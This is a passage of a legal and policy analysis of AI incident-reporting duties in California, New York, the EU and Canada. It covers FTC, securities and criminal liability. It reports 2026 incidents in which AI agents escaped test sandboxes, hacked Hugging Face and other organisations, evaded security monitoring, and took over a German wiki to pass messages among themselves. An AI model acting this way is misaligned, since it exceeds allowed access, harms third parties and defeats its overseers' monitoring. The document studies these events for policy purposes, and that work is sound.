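Collecting the money would be harder. The government could pursue the company's bank accounts in Canada or payments that Canadian customers owe it. The government could not simply take the property of a Canadian subsidiary, which is legally a separate company. In 2018 Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to let creditors of Chevron, the American oil company, collect from its Canadian subsidiary.

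An American court probably wouldn't help Canada collect these penalties. California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments excludes any "fine or other penalty", and American courts have long declined to enforce other countries' penal laws. Bill C-34 says that its administrative penalties are meant "to promote compliance with this Act and not to punish". That wording may help the government defend the penalties under Canada's constitution, but a Californian judge would still see a sum payable to a foreign government for breaking its rules. A fine imposed after a criminal conviction might be slightly easier to collect, because the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty provides for help in collecting such fines as far as each country's law allows.

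Orders to change behaviour are also hard to enforce across borders. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block the order's enforcement in the United States. In October 2025, the British regulator Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

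OpenAI has much more to lose in Canada than 4chan had in Britain, because it sells subscriptions to Canadian consumers and businesses. It has also fought its Canadian cases in court, including the order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, instead of ignoring them. Losing access to the Canadian market is therefore a stronger threat to OpenAI than debt collection. But Bill C-34 gives the Commission no express power to have a service blocked or removed from app stores, which British courts can order under the Online Safety Act.

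Blocking ChatGPT would hurt millions of people who had done nothing wrong, so a Canadian court would be reluctant to order it over one missed referral. The EU's Digital Services Act has a milder solution: a company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, and authorities can hold that representative liable for the company's violations. Parliament could require the same of large chatbot operators and also make them keep enough money in Canada to cover a fine.

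## Must developers report accidents and dangers in their own models?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already have to report some accidents involving those models, but the duties are narrow. In California, a developer might not have to report it when a model breaks out of a test and hacks another company. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's rules apply to testing.

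California, New York and the EU have each passed laws requiring developers to report accidents and dangerous events involving their own models to an authority. Such a report is called an incident report.

### The duties in California, New York and the EU

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It is the law that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking that February. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of these events:

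- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results;
- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

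A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight.

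The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

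The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they ignore it.

New York's law uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, as does Illinois's SB 315. The law got its final form from an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), highlights the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days.

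When that deadline starts may matter as much as its length. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In California, a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event qualifies. New York's wording leaves less room for a slow legal review.

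In the EU, the AI Act puts a reporting duty on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Under Article 55, these providers must keep records of serious incidents and report what they know about them, along with possible fixes, "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

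A voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Euronews (2026) reported that most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not. Meta still has to report serious incidents under Article 55, though it has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

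| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
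| What counts | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
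| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An anonymised annual summary, from 2028 | Not the report itself, unless the company publishes it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

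The EU's 3% fine matches the main fine in Canada's Bill C-34. California's $1 million fine is less than a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every half hour, so in California such a company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation or closer attention from a regulator than about the fine.

### An agent escapes and nobody is hurt

Suppose a large developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model finds a flaw in its test environment, reaches the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. Nobody is injured, and the other company spends a modest sum on repairs.

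In California, most of the definition does not apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. Only the provision on deceiving the developer could apply, and the event has to satisfy every part of it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied that provision to a similar event in July, when OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

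Their doubts apply here too, because an agent that merely exploits a flaw may not have deceived anyone. The case for deception is much stronger if the agent forged credentials or disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitoring. The fact that the incident happened during a test is less of an obstacle. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of those, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

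The hardest part is showing that the incident demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. A small theft of files falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The developer could say, perhaps sincerely, that the incident revealed nothing new about the model's abilities. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge such a claim without the details a report is supposed to provide.

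California's Office of Emergency Services might still learn of the escape indirectly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. But the developer decides how thorough its assessments are, and the summary need not describe each incident. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That would expose a developer to liability for publicly denying that it had ever lost control of a model, but probably not for saying nothing.

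The result in New York would be the same for now, because its law uses the same definition. But the RAISE Act lets the new office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could try, without new legislation, to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody. A developer would no doubt object that an agency cannot use its rules to rewrite the statutory definition of an incident. The office could reasonably answer that the Act expressly lets it consider requirements beyond those listed.

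The EU's rules fit the event better. Copying a few files might not count as serious harm to property, but a developer that signed the code would probably have five days to report the attack if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. If the files contained personal data, the theft might also breach the EU's fundamental-rights rules. The developer's best defence would be that the model was still in testing and that the AI Act largely exempts research.

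In all three places, the hacked company may have its own duties, such as telling customers about stolen data, but it can only report a break-in it has noticed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face followed weeks of warnings inside OpenAI. An internal team saw models reaching the internet from their test environment in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

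Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July started the company's investigation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on another company quickly once it knew that its agents were responsible. If the event was a critical safety incident, California's deadline for reporting it would have been 4 August, counting from the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. New York's would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. According to KQED, OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The public cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, because such reports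 are exempt from California's public records law.

OpenAI's earlier silence was probably lawful, but it is harder to defend on policy grounds. According to Axios' summary of the company's technical report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May the agents had escaped a test but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. Under a rule covering near misses, a state official could have received a report more than six weeks before the attack.

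The official may well not have done anything useful with the report. Reporting might have helped more inside OpenAI. The company said that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board its agents had improvised, or understand why the agents' communication mattered. A duty to report requires a senior person to ask what happened and sign an account of it. In this case, that might have been enough to stop the tests.

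OpenAI's August findings also make the legal question closer than it was in July, when Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to The Next Web, an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. That looks much like deception used to subvert monitoring. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do, and a prosecutor would surely quote the phrase as evidence of increased risk. It remains debatable whether the risk was catastrophic, as SB 53 uses the word.

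Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Two of the three victims had not noticed, according to the headline of another report, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

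Those two organisations might never have found out if Anthropic had chosen not to look, or not to tell them. KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others does not prove that nothing went wrong there. Those companies may not have carried out a search as large as 141,000 runs. A voluntary system makes the companies that search hardest look the most dangerous.

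Another case came to light in September, this time before the company disclosed it. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and written about 18,000 posts, using the wiki to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The company said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events and promised its own disclosure framework.

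The European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki by 7 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the standard of "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline in the code applied, if any. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown measurable harm. An official could still reasonably find the event alarming, because thousands of agents had taken over a stranger's website and talked to each other there without permission.

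### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission has so far requested information but has not opened formal proceedings. In early September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported the first known requests under the Commission's new powers, without naming the recipients. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

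Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

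Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

The companies' strongest argument relies on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. If the Act did not apply to that model, OpenAI had no duty under Article 55 to report what the model did.

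The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception probably does not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach other people's servers, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended to test them there.

The Commission has a better argument under the duty to manage risk. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. That word would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission might therefore pursue the companies for poor precautions without deciding whether they had to file an incident report.

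Even so, a company could argue that the provision covers only the development of models that eventually reach the market, so the Act never applies to a model it doesn't release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part in the Hugging Face attack. If Sol was already on sale in Europe at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to describe Sol's part in the attack as pre-market research.

The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot penalise what they did before 2 August. The duties applied in the summer, but the Commission could not impose fines until that date, which was after the attacks. Even if that argument succeeded, the Commission could still fine them for giving it incomplete answers now, because that is a separate ground for a fine.

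An exemption for research makes less sense for agents that can leave the laboratory on their own than for models that do nothing outside it until someone sells them. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by the European think tank cep, compares the situation with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. It urges the Commission to clarify how it will treat serious incidents that occur before release. If the Commission's reading fails in court, EU legislators could end the exemption at the point where a model under test enters someone else's system. Ordinary research would stay exempt, and Hugging Face would have the protection the Act already gives a product's users.

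### What should stay confidential?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish their agents' traces, which record what engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would let outside experts check a company's account of an accident. But a trace of a successful hack also shows others how to repeat it, so publishing one before the victims repair their systems would invite more attacks.

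The danger is greater when a discovery affects everyone. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that protect payments, passwords and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

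A company that discovers how to break a widely used form of cryptography should tell an authority that can assess the danger and help organisations switch to something safer. It should not keep quiet, since somebody else may find the same weakness. But it also should not publish the method while banks and hospitals still rely on that cryptography, because replacing it throughout an economy can take years.

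The state laws would probably not have required even that. A model that discovers a weakness has not injured anyone or deceived its developer, so there is no critical safety incident to report. The discovery might appear in a summary of an internal risk assessment, if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. The EU's duty is limited in much the same way, because it applies only once an incident has happened. All three laws mainly cover accidents, but some of the most important information a developer holds is about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

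It also matters which authority receives the reports. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, though their joint statement announced no pause. The agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness remain unrepaired. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure and warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A good reporting rule would therefore set an end date for secrecy, or at least require someone outside the security agencies to review it.

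SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records on the ground that releasing them could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". That is a sensible reason to withhold technical details, but a much weaker one for hiding the existence of every incident. Telling the public that a model broke into three companies would help an attacker very little, and customers, investors and legislators could all use the information.

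The annual summaries will not fill that gap. California's first is due from January 2027 and will contain anonymised and aggregated information. Only a few companies train models this large, and few events are likely to qualify, so the state may struggle to describe an event usefully without revealing the company involved.

Partial publication can also mislead. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning their tendency to pursue aims their developer did not intend. In a review published on 20 October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

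METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, since describing how models evade a monitor could help others do the same. But someone who read only the public version could still have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every statement in that version was true.

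SB 53 partly addresses this in the documents it requires developers to publish. A company may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, but not whether it would have reassured or alarmed them. Only someone who has read both versions can tell them that, as METR did. A law could require such a review and let the reviewer publish a conclusion without the details behind it.

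Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a rapid report would interfere with repairs, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account once the danger has passed. Authorities should also be able to warn other companies with the same flaw. In the Hugging Face case, this would have meant an immediate confidential warning to the victim and the government, a brief public notice soon after, and the technical report once everyone had repaired their systems. OpenAI more or less followed that order in July and August, but no law clearly required it to.

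### What US senators have sought

Congress has not imposed a general duty on developers to report accidents or dangers in their models. In December 2025 Senators Katie Britt, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, wrote to leading AI companies asking them to commit to timely and consistent disclosures about their models' risks. Any commitment the companies made in reply would be hard to enforce, like OpenAI's promises to Evan Solomon.

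SB 53 can give a voluntary promise some legal force. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI promised in its framework to disclose every time a model escaped a test environment, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if it failed to disclose an escape. OpenAI could later withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

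By September 2026 senators were negotiating over a federal duty of care for AI developers, and in October the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework of their own. A duty of care is broader than a reporting duty because it covers how a company builds and tests its models, but it does less about near misses. If an agent escapes and does no damage, there may be nobody with a claim, and the company can repair the flaw without telling anyone. After a serious accident, victims would also need the company's records of earlier escapes to show it had been careless. A duty of care would therefore work much better alongside a reporting duty.

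The proposals are part of a debate over whether a federal law should override the states' AI laws. President Trump has pressed for such a law, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order telling officials to draft one. The order cannot itself repeal SB 53, and the Senate has been wary of overriding state laws. In July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

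Supporters of an override reasonably complain about duplication, since a developer may soon have to report one accident to agencies in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels on different timetables. But California and New York already allow for a federal reporting system. Either state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards, and developers can then comply by meeting the federal requirements, though they would still have to send New York a copy of each report. Congress could therefore create a single national report without overriding the state laws, as long as its standard was at least as strict as the states' and the state agencies agreed to accept it.

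If Congress overrode state law before creating a federal reporting duty, the incident reports required by SB 53 could end immediately, because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it. Congress does not appear to have passed either an override or a duty of care by early December 2026. If it passed only the override, an American developer whose agent hacked an American company might have to report the hack to the European Commission but not to any authority in the United States.

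## Who else can act when a company conceals a risk?

Consumer regulators, investors, prosecutors and a company's own employees can act under existing law, without a new reporting duty. They have fairly good legal tools against a company that lies about a danger or tells half the truth, but weaker ones against a company that says nothing.

### Deception and unfairness under the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main American consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To establish deception, the agency must show that:

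- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about the product.

The FTC set out this test in 1983 and presumes that information about safety is material. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed.

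An omission usually counts as deception only if it makes something the company said or implied misleading. In *International Harvester* (1984), a tractor maker knew for years that hot fuel could spurt from the tank when a driver loosened the cap. Accidents burned several people and killed one. The FTC held that the company's failure to give an adequate warning was not deceptive, because consumers have no particular belief about most things a seller doesn't mention. But it found the failure unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

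Unfairness is therefore the better theory against a chatbot company that made no safety claims and kept quiet about a hazard. It fits the Tumbler Ridge case poorly because the people at the school were not injured as consumers of ChatGPT. The FTC could try deception instead if OpenAI said it referred serious threats to the police but didn't. The agency would have to show that the claim mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT.

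For a first violation of section 5, the agency can usually obtain only an order to stop. A company that breaks that order risks fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC demanded marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. That combination suits a deception case, because the agency can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

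On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. That is hard to judge from outside, since OpenAI also received a subpoena. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

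The FTC can also use Section 5 to enforce voluntary promises, as it has long done against companies that break their own privacy policies. On 29 September AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A general statement that companies should develop technology safely is too vague to enforce under Section 5, but a public promise to tell customers about every security incident within two days would be specific enough.

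In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. It is unclear which statute would support a penalty for ignoring the mandate. A company that publicly agreed to follow it and then hid an incident would be easier to pursue.

State attorneys general may be the more immediate threat. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Many state consumer protection laws allow fines for a first violation.

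### The Public Citizen suit

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). The defendants had not responded by 13 November, and no court had ruled.

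The plaintiffs must first show that they may sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided the work was not just preparation for a lawsuit. The nonprofits will probably have to rely on that ruling. Even if they win, people injured by an AI system would not be compensated, because the law allows injunctions and restitution but not damages.

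*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, mainly argues that the companies should not build something they admit is dangerous. It is close to the opposite of a concealment case, because it quotes the companies' own warnings at length and says they "have been frank". It does mention that OpenAI took days to discover its agents' attack in July.

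Suing over a particular false safety claim would be a better use of the law against concealment than suing to halt an industry's research. The plaintiffs would need to show only that the claim was likely to deceive the public, and a judge would find it much easier to order a correction.

### Securities law and Anthropic's public offering

The complaint also quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies publish such warnings partly because investors can sue them for leaving out risks.

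The usual basis for such a suit is Rule 10b-5(b), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule prohibits false statements of material fact and omissions of material facts needed to make the company's statements "not misleading". An investor must also prove that the company acted knowingly (or, in most courts, recklessly), that she relied on the misleading statement, and that it caused her loss.

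In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that an upcoming international shipping rule would make much less useful. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its filings, and its share price fell about 41% after it revealed a drop in storage business. Investors argued that SEC rules had required it to disclose the trend. The Court held that breaking that requirement was not enough by itself. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths, so investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

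If an AI company warns investors that its agents "could" break into other companies' systems when they already have, the warning may be a misleading half-truth because it presents a past event as only a possibility. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *In re Alphabet* (2021). Google had found a flaw that exposed users' private data, and an internal memo allegedly warned that disclosing it would bring regulatory scrutiny. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The court let the case proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

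A public offering adds a stricter form of liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or half-truth, or if it omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". The Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie* that this last ground covers pure omissions. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation.

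Damages under section 11 can be very large. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. No omission from its registration statement is publicly known, but if it had left out a fact it had to disclose, and the share price had fallen to $63 when the fact came out, buyers could have claimed up to $20 a share, or $19.6 billion in total, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Section 11 also ignores any amount an investor paid above the offering price. Fortune put the shares about 45% above that price on 4 December, so an investor who still held them at that level would have no section 11 damages.

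Securities law compensates shareholders, not the people a concealed danger injures. It also covers only facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Few investors would have cared about one banned ChatGPT account in June 2025, however much it mattered to people in Tumbler Ridge. A pattern of AI agents escaping from tests is much more likely to meet that standard.

Silence is legally riskier for listed companies in some other places. Ontario's Securities Act lets investors sue when a company fails to disclose a material change promptly. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish price-sensitive inside information as soon as possible, though it allows some delays.

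### Criminal negligence in Canada

Causing death by criminal negligence carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment in Canada. Section 219 of the Criminal Code defines criminal negligence as showing "wanton or reckless disregard for the lives or safety of other persons", either by doing something or by failing to carry out a duty "imposed by law". There is no general duty to rescue, and no statute required OpenAI to report the shooter, so prosecutors would have to find a legal duty elsewhere.

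They might try section 217, which says that anyone who undertakes to do something has a legal duty to do it if failing to may endanger life. The plaintiffs in the American lawsuits say OpenAI publicly undertook to refer threats. But in *R. v. Browne* (1997), Ontario's Court of Appeal required a clear and binding commitment. A woman had swallowed a bag of crack cocaine, and her friend told her he would take her to hospital, then called a taxi instead of an ambulance. She died, but the court held that his words were not an undertaking. A company's general description of its policy, which leaves each decision to its staff, seems even less likely to count as one.

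A duty can also come from the common law. If a court held that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care under Canadian negligence law, prosecutors could rely on that ruling in a later case. Using it to punish the June 2025 decision would be much less fair, since nobody had recognised the duty at the time.

Prosecutors would also have to show a marked and substantial departure from how a reasonable person would have behaved. For an organisation, section 22.1 requires them to prove two things. First, a representative, such as an employee or contractor, committed the offence, or the combined conduct of several representatives amounted to it. Second, the senior officer responsible for that part of the business, or the senior officers together, departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

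This would suit a case where one employee recognises a threat and another fails to pass on the warning. It also means prosecutors don't need to show that the chief executive was at fault. In *R. v. Metron Construction* (2013), where a suspended work platform had collapsed and killed four men, a site supervisor counted as a senior officer. The company pleaded guilty, and Ontario's Court of Appeal raised its fine to $750,000.

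The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI executives overruled investigators, which would be important evidence on the second question. However, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the failure to report contributed significantly to the deaths. That would be very hard because it is uncertain what police would have done.

### The criminal investigation in Florida

The best-known criminal investigation of an AI company over a user's violence is in Florida. State Attorney General James Uthmeier announced it in April 2026, a year after the Florida State University shooting. He said the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

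Uthmeier relies on the Florida rule that someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). But ChatGPT isn't a person, and an aider must normally intend the crime to happen. Prosecutors would have to attribute that intent to OpenAI, probably through an employee, and no public evidence suggests that any employee wanted the shooting to happen or knew about it beforehand.

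The subpoenas cover failures to report a risk, because they ask for OpenAI's policies on threats to others and on reporting past, present or future crimes. According to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*, OpenAI says it identified the suspect's account after learning of the shooting and gave the information to police. If so, this is a weaker case of withholding than Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the messages months earlier.

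The investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier said he would seek new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes (Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). This suggests that he doubts the current law is sufficient, though he may only want it to be clearer. He has also brought a civil suit against OpenAI, but the company does not appear to have faced criminal charges by early December.

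Under American federal law, a person commits misprision of felony only if they know that a federal felony has taken place, fail to report it and take some active step to conceal it. A company that merely kept quiet about a user's plans would not commit this offence.

Concealing information is legally much riskier once an agency starts asking questions. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of misprision and of obstructing the FTC's investigation, and a judge sentenced him to probation. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic who are now answering the FTC's subpoenas could face similar charges if they conceal information from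 the agency.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 30 September 2026 a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on AI agents that hack. Its chair, Josh Hawley, argued for treating agents as products, as his AI LEAD Act would. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that the FTC Act and state negligence law could already support civil cases. He was less confident about criminal law, because hacking offences may require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, similarly warns that existing law may not give a clear answer.

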